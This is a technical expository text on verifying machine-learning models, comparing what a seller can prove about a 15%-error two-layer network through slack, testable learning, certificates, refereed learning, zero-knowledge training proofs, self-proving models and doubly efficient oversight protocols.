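A seller who cannot prove that a network is near-optimal may still be able to prove a weaker claim. Suppose a two-layer network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and errs on 15% of fresh examples. If ε is 2 percentage points, the network is near-optimal only if no network of this shape has a loss below 13%. Each claim below is easier for an honest prover to prove, but several put no lower bound on L(H).

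### A multiple of the best loss

With a slack of α, the claim becomes L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε, which is the same as

L(H) ≥ (L(h) − ε)/α.

For α = 3, the seller only has to show that no network in the class has a loss below 4.3%.

An honest prover can establish a lower bound on the best loss, L(H), by running any training algorithm that provably comes within a factor α of it. If an algorithm always reaches a loss of at most 3·L(H) + 0.02, and it reaches 15% on the buyer's data, then L(H) must be at least 4.3%. The seller can then deliver any network with a loss of 15% or less, including one that gradient descent found. The buyer has to know that the algorithm ran correctly and that its guarantee covers the buyer's data.

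If LWE is as hard as Tiegel assumes, no efficient algorithm has such a guarantee on arbitrary data, for any constant α, when the class contains all halfspaces. When the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial-time algorithms can achieve a constant-factor guarantee for halfspaces and for single neurons.

This doesn't carry over to wide two-layer networks. Even the best halfspace is barely more accurate than random guessing on Tiegel's striped Gaussian data, but a network with one threshold neuron for each stripe boundary labels nearly every example correctly. For 100 inputs, about 320 neurons are enough. L(H) is then close to zero, so an efficient learner with constant slack would have to predict the stripes well, which would break the LWE assumption. The argument applies to any class whose width grows faster than the square root of the number of inputs.

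With slack, the claim also gets weaker as the best loss rises. When α = 3, the claim becomes trivial once L(H) reaches one sixth, because a coin flip then satisfies it.

### Inputs from a known distribution

In testable verification, soundness holds for all data, but the honest prover only has to succeed when the inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. If the verifier accepts the 15% network, the buyer knows that nothing in the class has a loss below 13%, just as with the full claim. But an honest seller whose data don't follow the known distribution may fail to convince the verifier.

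Bun and colleagues, who defined this setting in July 2026, give protocols for two concrete classes. Both protocols work for every distribution. For unions of k intervals on a line, the verifier needs on the order of √k/ε² examples, slightly fewer than in Mutreja and Shafer's protocol. For unions of k disjoint boxes in a fixed number of dimensions, the verifier needs a number of examples that grows with k as k^(6/7), up to logarithmic factors, whereas learning needs a number proportional to k. But the verifier's number also grows as a power of 1/ε, and ignoring constants, the exponent is already about 1,000 in two dimensions.

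The paper proves only a lower bound for testable verification. Suppose m random inputs are labeled by coin flips. If the share of labels that the best-fitting member of the class gets right typically exceeds the share it gets wrong by more than 4ε, the verifier needs on the order of √m examples. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs with a million coordinates and ε = 0.02, that is about 12,500 examples, ignoring constants.

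None of these protocols has an efficient honest prover, since the paper doesn't limit the prover's work. The verifier receives a description of the data distribution and the best member of the class, then checks every other member to confirm that none does better on the described distribution. It also tests whether its own examples match the description, but only closely enough to ensure that every member has about the same loss on the examples as on the described distribution.

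An honest prover can run a testable learner, whose running time is known. The verifier draws the examples, and a delegation protocol proves that the prover ran the learner on them correctly. The learner either rejects or returns a near-optimal model, so the prover doesn't need a separate argument about L(H). Bun and colleagues cite testable learners for decision trees of size s on uniform inputs, which take n^O(log(s/ε)) steps, and for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, which take about n^(1/ε²). With n = 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, learning a tree of size 16 takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps and learning a halfspace takes about 10²⁰⁰, ignoring constants. The verifier saves little work, because these learners may need nearly as many examples as steps.

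The LWE bounds for Gaussian inputs still apply. They rule out a running time polynomial in 1/ε for halfspaces, and the striped data rule out efficient provers for wide two-layer networks even at a large fixed ε.

Combining slack with testability lets the prover return a halfspace instead of some other model. Bun and colleagues first run an improper testable learner, then search for the halfspace that agrees best with its output. If the best halfspace has a loss of 5%, the improper model also has a loss of about 5%, so the two disagree on at most about 10% of inputs. The search therefore finds a halfspace that disagrees with the improper model on at most about 10% of inputs, which gives it a loss of at most about 15%. In general, the method guarantees a loss of 3·L(H) + ε using only random examples, and takes about as long as the improper learner.

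### A smaller class or a named baseline

The buyer can also keep the strict inequality and compare the network with a smaller class. Suppose the 100 inputs are yes-or-no answers, and the smaller class consists of rules that use only three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs and 256 rules for each choice, or about 41 million rules. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 114,000 examples are enough to measure the loss of every rule to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. For each choice of inputs, the best rule gives the more common label for each of the eight combinations of answers. The buyer can compute these best rules on a laptop without a prover.

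With rules on ten inputs, there are already 1.7 × 10¹³ choices. A powerful prover could help with such comparisons, but making them also brings back the hardness of learning. If sparse noisy parities are hard to learn, a class of parities on ten positions is enough to make the search slow. If the class contains all halfspaces, the LWE bounds apply again.

A baseline can also be a training procedure. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how a seller can prove that a network is as valid, on the buyer's own data, as the output of a stated statistical query algorithm, such as gradient descent. The seller publishes the network and the answers to the algorithm's queries. The buyer reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover every query, then checks all the answers on fresh examples.

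This saves examples because the published answers fix the queries before the buyer looks at any data. An algorithm that chooses each query after seeing earlier answers from the same sample can overfit. For k queries with tolerance τ, the best methods for preventing this need about √k/τ² examples, while checking a fixed list needs only about log(k)/τ². Training the 1,000-neuron network for 10,000 steps involves about a billion queries. With a tolerance of 0.01, the buyer needs about 520,000 examples, while the seller needs on the order of 300 million. The certificate is about a gigabyte.

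The seller makes the certificate once, and any number of buyers can check it, each on their own distribution. A buyer saves no computing time, because checking means repeating every training step. If the algorithm uses random numbers, as gradient descent does for its initial weights, Ngo and Kim's certificates require the algorithm to draw those numbers in a constant number of rounds. The certificates are then secure only against provers with limited computing power.

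No hardness result prevents an honest seller from producing such a certificate, because the seller only has to run the algorithm. For the same reason, a certified network can be poor. If the labels are the parity of 1,000 bits, a seller can certify a network with 50% loss, since ordinary gradient descent would do no better on the buyer's data. Ngo and Kim also prove that, in a broad class of protocols built on statistical queries, the verifier must make at least 2^Ω(√d) queries to verify near-optimality for a hypothesis class with VC dimension d.

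### Two competing provers

A buyer with offers from two sellers may only want to know which network is better. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study a verifier that chooses between two models with the help of two provers, at least one of which is honest. The chosen model's loss must be at most α times the better model's loss, plus an error η.

Without provers, the buyer needs about 120,000 labelled examples to measure both networks' losses to within half a percentage point, which lets it choose one whose loss is within one point of the better network's. Alternatively, the buyer can ask a single prover to label the inputs, and hide among them some whose labels the buyer already knows. If the prover mislabels 1% of the inputs, the buyer will catch it with 99% probability using about 460 hidden examples. With two competing provers, the buyer needs only one label. Both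 provers report all the labels and both networks' outputs, and if their reports differ, the buyer checks one point of disagreement and believes the prover that was right about it.

The provers also need fewer labels if the buyer accepts some multiplicative slack. For a slack of 1 + ε, the verifier draws about (1 + 1/ε²)/η unlabelled inputs, and the provers look up about 1 + 1/ε² true labels. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that is 10,100 inputs and 101 labels, ignoring constants. If a rival offers a network with 13% loss, this guarantee allows a loss of up to 15.3%, so the verifier might still choose the 15% network. With an additive error of one point and no slack, the verifier would have to choose the rival's network.

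A purely multiplicative guarantee, with η = 0, is much harder to provide. It matters when both models err very rarely, for example when one errs on one input in a billion and the other on two. The verifier then needs random inputs on which the models disagree, but it would almost never find any by itself. Canetti and colleagues solve this by having a prover state how many such inputs there are.

1. One prover states the total and splits it into two parts, for inputs that start with 0 and inputs that start with 1.
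2. If the total is false, at least one part must be false. The other prover points to it, and the first prover has to split that part by the next bit.
3. After d rounds for d-bit inputs, a single input remains, and the verifier checks it directly.

The verifier can then pick a random number up to the total, say 617, and have the provers find the 617th disagreement in the same way. For uniform inputs and classification error, the verifier needs only one query to the true labels to get a model whose loss is within a factor of 1 + ε of the better model's. For other losses and distributions, the factor is 3 + ε.

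The honest prover may need exponential time to count the disagreements. Canetti and colleagues prove that exponential time is unavoidable when the prover can only query the models. They also show that if the prover can inspect the models, a polynomial-time protocol could be used to solve problems like 3-SAT efficiently. So no such protocol exists unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

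The single query also requires someone who can label an input the verifier chooses. In the additive protocol, that input is one of the buyer's scans, so a radiologist can label it, but in the purely multiplicative protocol it may be a meaningless string of bits. If the verifier sees only random labelled examples, it needs at least about 1/η of them.

Winning the comparison shows only that the rival offered nothing much better than the 15% network, not that this network is near-optimal. On data with a hidden lattice pattern, neither of two efficient sellers would find the good network.

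### Proof that the training took place

Cryptographic proofs of training let a seller show that it ran a stated program while keeping its data and weights secret. The seller first commits to both by publishing short fingerprints that prevent later changes, then proves that each step followed the program. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof means the seller almost certainly did not swap in a forbidden example, skip an update or change a training setting.

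The honest prover needs only enough computing power, not luck or insight. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving inference (a single use of a finished model), because training is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

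The largest models whose training has been proved step by step use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. Verification took less than four seconds. The table compares this with an earlier system for full training and a later one whose proof skips the training steps. The figures for those two systems come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

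| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Time for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | One step of full training | 882 s | 218 s |
| zkLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | One LoRA step on one example | 122–249 s | 156–554 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | Loss on a text of 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 138–206 s, once per model |

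Proving 1,000 steps for the slowest model in the zkLoRA tests would take about nine days, including commitments, and would cover only 1,000 examples. The two-layer network is far smaller. If the proving time per step fell in proportion to the number of weights, scaling Kaizen's figure would give an estimate of about a day for 10,000 steps.

The proof tells the buyer how the network was produced but, as with any delegated computation, not how good it is. It establishes something about quality only when combined with a theorem about the training program. For example, if the program is a testable learner and the buyer supplies the examples, a proof that the learner returned this network also proves that the network is near-optimal.

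Other proofs concern the result of training instead of the process. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company can prove that a secret model reached a stated score on a stated data set. But if the company knew the data set in advance, it could have trained on it. Liang and colleagues prevent this by requiring the company to commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the test data. Their proof covers only the evaluation, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. The reported times are sums of measurements for the main operations, not measurements of a complete run.

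This can measure L(h) when the seller refuses to hand over the network. Proving the loss on 26,500 texts one after another, at 41 seconds each, would take almost 13 days, but inference proofs are getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that reportedly handles 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

The same method can prove that a model improves on an earlier one, with the earlier model as the named baseline. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it from 1.19 to 1.63 on the original kind of text. A proof of the improvement on biomedical text would not reveal the higher loss on the original kind unless the auditor tested for it. None of these proofs addresses L(H). *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise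 distinguishes evaluating a given model from PAC verification, which compares the model with a class.

### Proofs of single answers

With a loss of 15%, the buyer cannot be sure that any particular answer is correct. Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced in 2024, address this by proving each answer to a fixed verifier. For example, a model that computes greatest common divisors could answer 18 for 252 and 198 and add that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no larger one exists.

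Soundness holds for every input, so the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability however badly the model was trained. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues describe completeness as holding only on average over the inputs, so a poorly trained model fails to prove some answers. The buyer doesn't need a benchmark class or an estimate of L(H).

The honest prover still has to learn to give correct answers and proofs. If the task is to decrypt ciphertexts without the key, the cryptographic results rule out learning this efficiently from examples. The method also requires answers that have proofs. A diagnosis has no proof that a verifier could check from the scan alone, so the 15% network could not become self-proving for its original task.

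*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that self-proving models and PAC verification both rely on hand-designed proof systems. Hammond and Adam-Day instead train a neural network verifier on labelled examples, and test the approach on checking whether code meets its specification. This extends proofs to tasks without a formal definition of correctness. But a trained verifier that is right on average may still accept wrong answers on some inputs, so its soundness has to be measured rather than guaranteed.

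### Overseeing work that people cannot check in full

*How to Avoid Debate* applies doubly efficient proofs to AI systems whose work depends on human judgement. The task is a computation that can query an oracle, which stands for a person's answers or a database such as the web. The prover claims the computation gives a certain result, and the verifier has to check this with far fewer oracle queries than the computation makes.

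This is impossible in general, because the result may depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers change. The verifier can then check a few of the prover's reported questions and answers. The prover must also show that it computed each question properly and that the remaining steps are correct. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover starts by sending checksums that commit it to its record of answers.

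Against provers with limited computing power, the verifier asks about 1/ε questions, where ε is the fraction of changed human judgements the computation can tolerate. If the computation uses 10,000 judgements and tolerates changes to 1% of them, the verifier asks on the order of 100 questions. Against unlimited provers, the number of questions also grows with the number of rounds in which questions depend on earlier answers. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, one question is enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

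An error count is robust unless it is close to the threshold. Suppose a seller claims that the two-layer network errs on at most 15% of a large set of scans, but the true figure is 16%. To support the claim, the seller has to misreport at least 1% of the radiologist's labels, which a few hundred checks are enough to catch.

Robustness excludes some tasks that matter for oversight. Chen and colleagues use the example of a long contract in which every passage must be correct. If people judge 10,000 passages and the contract passes only if they approve all of them, one changed answer changes the result. They suggest asking several people about each passage and taking the majority, but this doesn't help here, because changing half the answers about one passage, only one in 20,000 of all the answers, is still enough to change the result.

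The proposal assumes that the honest prover can carry out the entire computation in polynomial time, including all 10,000 oracle queries. In practice, an AI system would probably have to predict most of the human answers. If 0.1% of its predictions were wrong and the verifier made 100 checks, rejecting at the first mistake, an honest prover would fail about 10% of the time.

The assumption also means that somebody must already have an efficient procedure for the task. Such procedures exist for tasks like counting errors. But the protocol cannot supply one for finding the best two-layer network or for proving that no better one exists, so the hardness results for near-optimality still apply.

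Earlier proposals used debate between two AI systems, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras adapted debate to polynomial-time provers. Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because it requires two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Refereed learning similarly assumes that one prover is honest, although Canetti and colleagues expect their protocols to work with two selfish provers with opposite goals.

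### The 15% network under each claim

For the two-layer network with 15% loss, only the first three claims in the table put a lower bound on L(H), and no known method lets an efficient seller prove any of them for a class this wide. The seller can still offer a comparison with simple rules, a contest with a rival's network and, if it keeps the weights secret, a proof of the measured loss. These may be enough for a buyer who would otherwise use a three-input rule or the rival's network. The table sets ε at 2 points for the first four claims and ignores small sampling errors.

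| Claim | What the honest prover does | What the buyer then knows | Hardness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal on any data | Finds the network and rules out better ones | No network in the class is below 13% | NP-hardness for proper provers, LWE for all efficient ones |
| Within a factor of 3, plus ε | Runs an algorithm with a proven factor | No network in the class is below 4.3% | LWE, for wide networks even with Gaussian inputs |
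| Near-optimal, with success promised only for Gaussian inputs | Runs a testable learner and proves its output | No network in the class is below 13% | LWE with Gaussian inputs |
| Near-optimal compared with rules on three inputs | Nothing, since the buyer can check | No such rule is below 13% | None |
| As valid as the output of a stated training algorithm | Runs the algorithm and publishes the query answers | The algorithm could have produced this network on the buyer's data | None |
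| Within one point of the better of two networks | Reports labels and both networks' outputs | The rival's network is not below 14% | None, unless the guarantee is purely multiplicative |
| The seller ran a stated program | Trains the network and proves every step | How the network came about | None |
| A secret network has the stated loss | Commits to the weights, then proves the evaluation | The loss is about 15% | None |
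| A single answer is correct | Proves each answer | Nothing here, because diagnoses have no such proofs | Hardness of learning to answer |
| A robust computation with human answers has the stated result | Carries out the whole computation | The error count is about right, after a few hundred checks | None for counting errors |
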